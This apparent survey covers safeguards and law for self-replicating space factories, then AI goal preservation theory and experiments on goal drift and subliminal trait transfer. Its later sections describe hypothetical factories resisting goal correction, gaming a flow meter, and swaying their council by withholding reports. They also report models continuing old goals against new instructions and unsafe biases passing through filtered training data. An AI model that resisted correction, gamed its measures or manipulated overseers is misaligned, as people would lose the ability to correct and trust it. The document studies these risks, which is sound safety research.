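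The broadcast architecture works best when people are nearby. Because of the signal delay from Earth, a central computer for Mars would have to be in Mars orbit or on the surface and make most decisions without waiting for Earth. Constructors on different terrain would also need different instructions.

A mistake in the central program or a forged broadcast would reach every constructor at once. The constructors would also have to remain simple, because one with enough memory to keep working through interruptions might store the complete instructions and eventually build without the broadcast. Freitas and Merkle note that local control is more robust and adaptable, but prefer central control for artificial replicators because it is safer.

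For machines that must carry their own plans, the Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the plans so that any copying error randomises the blueprint. With suitable encryption, one wrong bit in the stored version scrambles the whole program when the factory decrypts it. The factory then can't build anything, so it can't pass the error on. The encryption doesn't protect against a bit that changes after decryption, or against changes in what the factory learns.

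### Permission to stay alive

Broadcasts can also carry permission instead of instructions. *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, a 2005 paper by Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey, starts from the observation that body cells destroy themselves unless they keep receiving chemical signals to stay alive, which biologists call "death by default". NASA's asteroid swarm would use the same principle. If a worker spacecraft was damaged or endangering the others, a ruler spacecraft would stop sending it the signal, and the worker would shut itself down. According to *Time*, it would discharge its batteries and vent its fuel so that it wouldn't explode in a collision.

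A self-destruct command may not reach a machine, and a machine that learns could learn to ignore it. A machine built to destroy itself when a regular signal stops arriving will do so even if its receiver fails or the people in charge disappear. However, it will also destroy itself if someone jams the signal. Engineers could reduce this risk by having the machine first switch off, then destroy itself only if no reprieve arrives within a set time.

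For replicating factories, the signal could authorise replication alone. If a Martian factory received no signal for 30 days, it would stop making copies but continue making oxygen. A population that doubles once a year grows by about 6% in 30 days, so the delay in stopping would do little harm. The waiting period would have to be longer than the two weeks or so when the Sun interrupts communication with Mars. Halting replication would suit a settlement much better than self-destruction would, though a factory whose program had lost the rule would keep replicating without the signal.

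NASA's *Autonomic and Apoptotic Highly Distributed System* offers the self-destruct technology for other uses, including cloud computing. Programmers have tried versions of it in software, but the asteroid swarm never progressed beyond a concept. Some real spacecraft have timers that make them try to restore contact, rather than self-destruct, when no command arrives for a long time.

Nobody has tested any of these safeguards on a machine that replicates from raw materials, since no such machine exists. The evidence for them is indirect, and they differ in how much they depend on people nearby:

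| Safeguard | Would it work near another star? | Nearest thing to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld ingredients | No, unless the probe carried a fixed supply | None; the lunar scheme exists only on paper |
| Central manufacture | Yes, with a site at each star, but nobody could close it promptly | Ordinary factories |
| Replication counter | Yes | Telomeres, which cancers evade |
| Disabling program | Yes | None on a replicator |
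| Broadcast instructions | Only with a transmitter nearby | Remote control of spacecraft |
| Stay-alive signals | Yes, but withdrawal would take years | Software versions, and spacecraft timers that react to silence |

Ellery says that, of the safeguards he and Eiben explored in 2019, only error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe. But he is comparing the codes with the two kill switches, and the ban on learning would also work without supplies from home.

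### What the law requires

Freitas and Merkle want governments to prohibit any replicator that isn't inherently safe. They define an inherently safe replicator as one that can't survive mutation, can't evolve and doesn't compete with living things for resources. The Foresight guidelines, which are voluntary and concern molecular machines, go further and rule out replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A factory that replicates from Martian soil is meant to do this, so Freitas's plan for Mars would break a rule he later helped to write. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly".

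No space treaty mentions self-replicating machines either. The most important treaty is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 118 countries have ratified, according to The Space Review. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or companies carry them out, a point Robotics Law Journal (2020) emphasises in a discussion of robots. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. According to SpaceNews, the word "shall" in the article creates a mandatory duty. Some lawyers in the United States argue that the article can't restrict companies until Congress passes a law to implement it. Even if they are right, the government would still have its duty to other countries.

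Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty fits self-replicating machines fairly well because it applies to activities. If a company sends a seed to the Moon and the seed builds a thousand factories, the whole enterprise is still a national activity, and it would be hard to argue that the state's duty to supervise it ended with the first copy.

The rules on liability fit less well because they apply to objects that a state launches. A launching state must pay for damage its space object does on Earth regardless of fault, but for damage in space only if it or the people for whom it is responsible were at fault. A factory built on the Moon from lunar soil was never launched, so lawyers could dispute whether it counts as the launching state's space object. The treaty's clause on ownership suggests that it might, since it includes objects "constructed on a celestial body" among those launched into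 space.

Fault would also be hard to establish. Suppose a copying error in the thirteenth generation sends a mining robot into another country's base. The case for fault would be strong if the designers had left out ordinary error correction, and much weaker if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The Foresight guidelines recommend that replicating systems produce audit trails. A record of each factory's parent and program would help investigators find where the error arose and which other factories had inherited it.

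The treaty also limits how far the machines could spread. It guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies and forbids states from appropriating them by use or occupation. A country whose factories covered the whole of Mars would find it very hard to comply, even if it made no claim to the planet.

### Planetary protection

Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a policy on how to do this. It is not legally binding, but space agencies use it as a standard. COSPAR (2026) is the current version, which the committee's bureau approved in November 2025. According to Space Research Today (2026), the main changes were editorial improvements and new guidelines for missions to icy worlds.

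COSPAR sorts missions into five categories by their destination, what they will do there, and how much contamination could harm future research or the Earth. Missions to the Moon are in Category II, which covers places that are of interest to the study of life's origins but where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later investigations. Mars landers face stricter rules because Mars might have life, or places where microbes from Earth could survive.

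COSPAR's planetary protection policy has little to do with the scale of replication. COSPAR says the policy doesn't cover protecting the Moon and other bodies for their own sake, or protecting planetary environments. A lunar factory could therefore dig up millions of tons of soil without breaching it. Technicians could sterilise a seed bound for Mars before launch, but they couldn't clean the copies made there. Copies made from hot metal and glass might start out sterile, but they could pick up surviving microbes from the machine that built them. A warm factory that melted ice might give those microbes somewhere to grow, and later copies could spread them around the planet.

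Planetary protection officials have more immediate concerns. NASA (2026) calls its plans for crewed missions to the Moon and Mars its top priority, and people carry far more microbes than a sterilised machine does.

### Supervision across centuries and light-years

Supervising machines for centuries would require rules and institutions that last as long. NASA's planetary protection requirements for robotic missions took effect in September 2021 and were set to expire five years later (NASA, 2022). A 350-year terraforming project would span seventy such periods. The states responsible for supervision may not last either. The Soviet Union, an original party to the Outer Space Treaty, dissolved 24 years after the treaty took effect. Russia took over its obligations, but another state supervising a fleet of factories might not have such a clear successor. A state can also leave the treaty one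 year after giving notice.

The supervisors would also need to know what the machines were doing. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested a system in which the spacecraft monitored its own health and sent detailed data to the ground only when something was wrong. Sterritt and colleagues report that operators lost their intuitive feel for how the spacecraft behaved as a result, so engineers had it send regular summaries. A state with a million factories would also depend on summaries. If the factories produced them, a fault in their program could distort the information supervisors needed to find the fault, so inspectors would also have to examine some factories directly.

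Within the solar system, permission signals would be a practical way to meet the duty of continuing supervision. If the responsible state collapsed or lost interest, the signals would stop and replication would end without an order. If the signals controlled only replication, the settlers' oxygen supply would keep running, and a successor government could restart replication later. Someone would have to keep the codes secret for centuries while still passing them on, which would be difficult but would not require new physics.

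Signals would take years to reach machines near another star, so a state could supervise them closely only before launch, by testing the program and requiring a replication counter and error-correcting codes as conditions of a licence. It is doubtful whether this would count as the "continuing" supervision that the Outer Space Treaty requires. A cautious state could refuse to license any probe it couldn't control, which would turn Sagan and Newman's idea of voluntary restraint into law, but a state that read the treaty more loosely could still authorise a launch.

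## Theory of goal preservation in machines that learn and rewrite themselves

A probe that nobody can supervise would have to preserve its goals on its own. Some AI theorists think a capable enough machine would do this unprompted, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Such a machine would protect its program against drift, but it would also resist anyone who tried to correct a mistaken goal.

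### Why a machine might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument for goal preservation in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Suppose an oxygen factory for settlers on Mars can rewrite its program, and one possible edit would make it produce water instead. The factory predicts that the settlers would get less oxygen with the edit than without it, so it rejects the edit. The edited factory would give water a high score, but the unedited factory makes the decision, and it scores only oxygen.

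In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, which a machine pursues for their own sake. A factory should readily drop a subgoal, such as drilling at a particular site, when it finds a better one. He also thinks software may have more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve itself, because a program with many copies loses little if one stops running. By this reasoning, a replicating factory might let people scrap it if its offspring would make just as much oxygen without it, yet resist a small edit to the program they all share.

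The argument requires four things of a machine:

- It has final goals that concern the future.
- It can predict how a change to its program would alter what it does.
- It judges those predictions by its present goals.
- It can refuse the change.

Many designs for space factories don't meet these conditions. Von Tiesenhausen's internal control system corrects a cold furnace without predicting anything about its own program. A factory also has no chance to reject a copying error, because the error has already happened by the time anyone could judge it. The argument therefore applies mainly to deliberate changes by capable machines.

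Even a machine that meets all four conditions sometimes has a reason to change its goals. Omohundro gives three exceptions in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and Bostrom's list overlaps with his:

- Storing part of a goal may cost more than that part is likely to be worth.
- A machine may gain by adopting a goal that others can see, such as keeping its promises or punishing anyone who attacks it.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
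- Its goals may be about its own goals, as when a machine aims to become compassionate.

Omohundro thinks the memory needed to store a goal is unlikely to matter much, but it might matter more in a population of copies. A rule for what to do if the settlers leave Mars might never apply, so factories with a shared goal could reasonably keep the rule in a few factories and delete it from the rest. If those few failed, the rule would be lost.

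A machine may also have to restate its goals when its model of the world changes. If settlers altered their bodies to live in thinner air, the factory would have to work out what "breathable" now meant, and it couldn't do so by comparing oxygen levels alone.

People don't always protect their values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't care much about children but decides to have one, expecting to value it for its own sake. He suggests that such people may have a deeper goal of becoming a parent, or may not know exactly what their goals are. The argument that agents will preserve their goals is therefore more reliable for machines with precise goals than for machines whose goals are as vague and mixed as ours.

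### Judging the future by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. They represent a machine's goals by a utility function, a rule that scores what happens at each step between 0 and 1. If each step is a year, the machine tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

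where u₁ is this year's score, u₂ is next year's, and γ is a number below one that makes later years count for less. The machine can replace its utility function at any time.

Suppose the oxygen factory expects to score 0.8 every year if it keeps its goal, and γ is 0.9. The total is 0.8/(1 − 0.9), or 8. The factory then discovers that it could install a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1. Suppose that it would stop making oxygen afterwards, since it would score just as well without the effort. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value this switch differently:

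| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 8 | 8 | Could do either |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 8 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

Only the realistic factory reliably keeps its goal. The hedonistic factory changes its goal because its future self would then score everything at 1. The ignorant factory has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, so it could ruin itself by accident.

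Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will choose equally well, as judged by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers changes that bring no gain or loss. A factory that is a realistic agent could therefore shorten its program to save computing time, as long as its decisions remained equally good.

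The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how each change would affect it. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The assumption is a serious limitation for a factory that rewrites a program of billions of bits, because the factory could misjudge an edit and pass the mistake to all its descendants.

The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a chess-playing agent might leave its goal alone but tamper with the program that reports its wins. Similarly, a realistic factory that scores itself by the flow meter would keep that goal but might still send the same gas past the meter twice. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what people want to happen in the world. This would help, but the factory can only measure the oxygen in the tank with instruments, which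 can also be wrong.

A realistic agent resists correction for the same reason that it resists drift, which is that it judges any change to its utility function by the function it has now. Suppose the factory's present function rewards its meter reading, and it scores 1 a year by recirculating gas. The settlers offer it a new function that rewards only oxygen in the tank. If it accepts, it will stop recirculating gas and its meter reading will fall to 0.8 a year. Over ten years, refusing scores 10 by its present function and accepting scores 8, so it refuses.

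Having the factory learn its goals from people over time may not avoid this problem. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent has a reason to switch the learning off. The factory may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar drilling sites usually lowers expected output. Designers therefore need to address goal stability and the ability to learn separately.

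### Can a factory trust its offspring?

A factory that designs other factories has to judge whether they will keep its goals. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that arises if the factory requires proof that they will.

Suppose a parent factory acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe for the settlers. To build an offspring that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it needs a general guarantee that any action the offspring proves safe really is safe. It can't check every decision in advance, because the offspring will meet unforeseen conditions. Since both use the same axioms, the parent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

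Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out for any consistent set of axioms strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. If T is the set of axioms and P is any statement, the theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Suppose a parent factory could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove a specific case: if it can prove "venting the settlers' oxygen is safe", then venting the oxygen is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could therefore prove that venting the oxygen is safe. The same reasoning works for every other statement, true or false, so the factory could prove anything.

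LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents that build similar agents, which build others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The parent can get around the obstacle by giving its offspring weaker axioms and keeping an extra axiom that the weaker ones are reliable. The offspring must then weaken the axioms again for its own offspring. A seed with thirteen extra axioms could approve thirteen generations, and the last would have none left. This is like the shrinking tail in Ellery's replication counter, except that each generation also loses some ability to reason.

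This problem affects machines that decide for themselves whether a successor is safe. An ordinary self-replicating factory doesn't face it. Von Neumann's copier duplicates a description without first proving anything about it, and engineers can check the original program before launch.

Such machines might manage without proof, as people do when they train their successors. Programmers also prove many useful facts about real programs, despite the logical limits on what can be proved in general. Whether confidence short of proof is enough depends on the number of generations. If a parent could be 99.9% sure that each successor was sound, and the risks were independent, the probability that all were sound would be about 98.7% over 13 generations. Over the 10,000 generations that Ellery's probes would need to cross the Galaxy, it would be about one in 22,000.

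Probabilistic reasoning may offer a way around Löb's theorem. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues define trusting another agent as not preferring to modify it when given the chance, and they sketch proofs that some agents would trust later versions of themselves in this sense.

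In their simplest result, the agent chooses all at once how it will respond to every possible situation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself later, because it could have included the same behaviour in its original plan. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a real agent has to do new thinking as events happen. A seed couldn't write out in advance what each of its descendants should do in every dust storm.

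The next result from Demski and colleagues lets the agent make one decision at a time, but assumes that separate decisions won't clash. They illustrate the problem with coloured buttons, and factories could face something similar. Suppose a parent factory and its offspring must each fit an old or a new valve. Two new valves yield ten extra tons of oxygen, two old ones yield five, and a mismatch yields none. If each factory expects the other to fit an old valve, both will fit old ones, even though two new ones would yield more. The parent might then gain by modifying the offspring. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable".

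They also assume that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how its program works. This would often be false for replicators, because a shorter program takes less memory and less time to copy even if it leads to the same decisions. Their proofs therefore don't cover one of the most likely reasons for a factory to rewrite itself.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated working note, tries to relax another assumption, about how well an agent knows its own future choices. It finds that an error in this knowledge carries through to the result without growing, so trust would improve if the agent's self-knowledge did, but it doesn't show that self-knowledge would improve. Demski and colleagues say that such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

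### How long could values last?

Lock-in occurs when far fewer outcomes remain likely for an important feature of the long-term future that was previously uncertain. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that stable values may not require any single machine to be perfectly reliable. They think an institution could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it were staffed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

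Storage is the strongest part of their case, since error-correcting codes can correct random errors and copies in many places protect against a fire or an earthquake. But Finnveden notes in a separate discussion that codes can't recover data from a magnetic drive that has lost all its magnetism. An institution would have to keep moving the information to new equipment, which factories that can build their own memory could do as long as they kept working.

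The stored values also have to guide decisions that nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing complete minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have discussed many difficult cases with the institution's founders. When a new question arises, the institution starts a fresh copy of one of these minds and asks it to judge.

Suppose that after 400 years the settlers ask whether the factories should serve people who have altered their lungs to need half as much oxygen. The fresh judge's values have had no chance to drift, but it must learn some of the intervening history before it can answer, and what it learns might change them. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their answers. Less-informed copies could check the reasoning of those that had learned more. This would expose some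 of the arbitrary effects of learning, but not a mistake that every copy had from the start.

Finnveden and colleagues rely on resets, tests and supervision to deal with changes in a machine's values that come from learning, and admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. In *The Control Problem*, an online discussion, one participant complains that people attribute "a magical quality to error correction code" by assuming that it works at every level of a system. The complaint is fair to make about anyone who expects codes alone to keep a learning machine's values stable, but Finnveden and colleagues don't expect this.

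The longer a project lasts, the more reliable these measures need to be. For a 350-year terraforming project to have a 99% chance of keeping its values, the risk of losing them must average no more than about one in 35,000 a year. For a 50% chance over a million years, the risk must average no more than about one in 1.4 million a year. Nobody could establish such a low rate by watching an institution for a few decades. Finnveden and colleagues nevertheless think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it didn't meet aliens. Their estimate assumes that AGI exists, and it covers what is possible rather than what people will probably do.

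Enforcement is the part of lock-in least suited to space colonies. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one institution with uncontested military and economic power, whose loyal AI systems greatly outnumber any rivals. It would watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power, and stop others from leaving to colonise space. This seems feasible on one planet if the AI systems are loyal, but that requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect people to be able to solve this well enough for lock-in, given enough time and effort, but acknowledge that nobody has done so yet.

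Communication delays interfere more with resolving dilemmas under this scheme than with checking stored values. Two colonies ten light-years apart can still compare their stored values, because a twenty-year exchange is short compared with the time well-protected records would take to decay. Asking a central judge about an urgent dilemma would be much less practical, so each colony would need its own judge. Judges that started out identical could then reach different conclusions after learning different local histories.

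Distant enforcement would be slower still. If a colony ten light-years away rebelled, the news would take ten years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another hundred to reach the colony. In that time, Freitas's factories could cover a planet, which takes them about 24 years. The institution would therefore have to send loyal enforcers with every colony from the start. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one-in-1.4-million chance per year of abandoning the original values, one would abandon them about every 1,400 years. Its neighbours might contain it, but if it was on the frontier and expanded faster, it could claim much of the unsettled space. Finnveden and colleagues treat independent colonisation in many directions as another kind of lock-in, because it could make coordination permanently impossible.

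### Whether values should be fixed

Settlers who rely on machines for oxygen need those machines to keep making it. Stability could also protect things that most people would want to last, such as basic rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. It might stop competition from rewarding colonists who give up everything except expansion. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to prevent a later group from locking in bad values, since a society that can change in any direction can also become a permanent tyranny.

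However, the founders may choose the wrong goals. Suppose they program the factories to treat any Martian microbes as contamination and destroy them. A century later, people discover a native species and decide it deserves protection. If the original rule is fixed, the factories will go on killing the microbes, and this will count as success under the rule. A fault that made them ignore the rule would then do less harm than a perfect copy of it.

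An institution determined to prevent value drift might also suppress the thinking that could reveal such mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme version that halts philosophical inquiry, and a further version that also stops technological and social change. Incoherent values could survive this way because nobody would be free to examine them. Finnveden and colleagues describe this as a way to achieve stability but don't recommend it, and they warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

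More intelligence would not necessarily correct the founders' mistake. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine could become extremely good at finding microbes without questioning whether to kill them. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently reflective mind would discover and act on, institutions that kept investigating might eventually agree on them. But founders could prevent this by forbidding the investigation, and it would be reckless to design the first factory on the assumption that such truths exist.

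### Fixing a procedure instead

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For the factories on Mars, the final goal might be to carry out whatever an elected council decides, and the council's first instruction might be to produce oxygen. If the council later voted to protect the microbes, the factories would change their behaviour but keep their final goal. A realistic agent would have no reason to resist the new instruction, because following it would score well under its existing utility function.

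*Metagoals* (2024) doubts that designers could protect such an arrangement by making part of an advanced AI system unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed part. Omohundro similarly expects a machine to treat a ban on editing its own program as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to do what it can't. These are good reasons not to rely on barriers against a machine that would gain by crossing them. But by Omohundro's argument, a machine whose final goal is to follow the council would try to preserve that goal, so the barrier would mainly be a backup against errors.

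The harder problem is that the factories could influence the council. If they are scored on carrying out instructions, they have an incentive to steer the council towards easy ones, perhaps by withholding reports or exaggerating the resources needed to protect the microbes. AI researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without interfering. Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as a form of trust in which the machine has no preference for changing what people decide. Their theorems don't yet show how to build such a machine.

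*Metagoals* also considers moderated goal evolution, in which goals can change within limits. This would suit human values, which the paper describes as ambiguous and still evolving. But a limit on each change doesn't limit the total. Under a limit of 1% a year, councils could still cut the share of effort that goes to oxygen by more than half in 70 years. A rule could set a minimum share, but someone would have to choose it at the start and decide whether later councils could lower it.

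At least one rule has to stay fixed, even if it is only the rule for changing the others. The settlers would need to specify who can vote, how the factories verify the result and what happens if the council disappears. A waiting period before major changes would give people time to discover a forged vote or reconsider a bad one, but it would also delay urgent corrections.

Colonies around other stars would probably need their own councils, since instructions from a single council would arrive years out of date. Over thousands of years, the goals of different colonies' machines could then diverge widely, even if people authorised every change and no value drift occurred.

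## Experiments on goal drift in present AI systems

Nobody can try these arrangements on a self-replicating factory, but researchers can test AI systems that already work alone for long stretches. Most of these systems are language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. A language model that can use tools and carry out tasks by itself is called an agent. Some experiments measure whether an agent keeps the goal people assign it. Others test whether one model passes its traits to another through training. None of the models builds hardware or replicates, so the experiments can show ways that values can drift, but not how often a factory's values would drift.

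### Running a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage an imaginary investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every share served one goal at the expense of the other. The agents then received news articles and emails from the fund's stakeholders, which contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

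The drift score measures how much the share of an agent's budget invested in line with its goal falls under this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2, and the maximum is 1. After 30 simulated quarters, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly in every case.

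Another of their tests resembles the switch in Freitas's plan for Mars. The agent first had to make money, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Agents drifted more when this phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. Agents were worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. A Martian factory could fail in a similar way if it started oxygen production on time but left its replication machinery running.

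Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the first phase. Replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If a self-replicating factory had the same tendency, 24 years of replicating could make it harder to switch to another task.

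### Continuing another agent's work

Newer models drift less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini, the only older one they included. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record also included a 32-quarter first phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

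An offspring factory that read its parent's operating log could inherit drift in the same way, even if its program was a perfect copy and its instructions were correct. Designers could withhold the log, but the offspring would then lose the useful information in it. The risk also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most of the newer models recovered from the drift in GPT-4o mini's record.

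Menon and colleagues also changed some agents' instructions partway through, from pursuing profit to reducing emissions, and left them the record of their earlier work. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Settlers could have the same trouble giving a new task to a factory with a long history. A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would refuse the change. These models may have refused it or simply missed the new instructions, and the experiment doesn't show which.

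### Instructions against training

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents twelve tasks and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments that the check was necessary. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the rule was to perform the check and the comments contained arguments for speed.

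Saebo and colleagues infer that training had made the model value security more than speed. Values that a factory acquired in training might likewise override an objective in its instructions. Training will not always favour caution, since another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting people's privacy.

Agents can stay on task much longer when nothing pushes them off it. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per game. They followed people's requests 96–100% of the time, and at least 94% on the largest games. This is encouraging because the software had to condense each agent's record several times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that such condensing can silently erase information and so contribute to goal drift.

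The game builders did depart from their plans. On large games, one model's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, while its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Most of the unplanned work served the goal, often because someone had later approved an addition. Automatic checks for drift would have to allow such changes, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no standard way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation.

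### Traits hidden in unrelated data

One model often learns from another's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that the output never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
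3. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists.
5. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes becomes much more likely to choose cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Because they start with the same weights, the weight changes that train the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tend to move it towards the teacher in other respects. The researchers found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

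Later experiments also mostly suggest that a shared base model matters for passing traits between models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used an OLMo model with a preference for cats to train a Qwen model, which then chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills can pass between models too. A student with the same base as its teacher improved at counting letters by about 32 percentage points after training on the teacher's answers to other questions, while a student with a different base did not improve.

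Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a student model can pick up its teacher's preference even if the two do not share a base. In their number experiments with small models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. But when students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a shared base gave no consistent advantage.

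The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and its answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. Without the standing instructions it had seen in training, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. However, Tang and colleagues produced transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA.

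A shared base model is a serious concern for factories that train one another, because all descendants of one seed would have it unless designers arranged otherwise. Suppose a factory has learned from bad winters to put stored power ahead of oxygen, and trains its offspring on its drilling logs. The logs contain nothing about power, so an inspector might approve them, but the offspring could still acquire the preference.

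*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment closer to this case than the animal experiments. A teacher agent was given a bias towards an unsafe action, then recorded doing safe tasks that didn't call for it. The records were filtered for unsafe content, but students trained on them still inherited the bias.

Using different base models for parents and offspring would weaken some of these effects, but then factories could no longer compare their networks bit by bit. Training every offspring on a protected copy of the seed's original data would be safer, though the offspring would not learn from the parent's experience.

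### What happens over several generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models, each trained from the same base model on data from the generation before. The trait weakened sharply in the first generation and slowly after that. By the tenth, an internal measure of it was at 57.5% of the original teacher model's level. Extrapolating the fitted curve gives about 56% after thirteen generations and 45% after a hundred. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would vanish, and the study followed only one trait, which was harmless.

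Other changes can grow with repeated training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Abdel Sadek repeatedly trained a safe model on its own safe answers, adding a harmless cue each time. Over successive rounds, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests. Checking each round's answers for harmful content would not have revealed the cause. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. Factories would therefore need to test their offspring's behaviour broadly, as well as checking for faults already known in the parents.

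### Agents that update themselves

Agents can also change without a teacher. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents updated their own memory, weights or workflow (the sequence of steps they use to solve a problem). In the memory test, an agent summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code while it could see those lessons. In the workflow test, software searched for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems. The researchers also tried simple fixes, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

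| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

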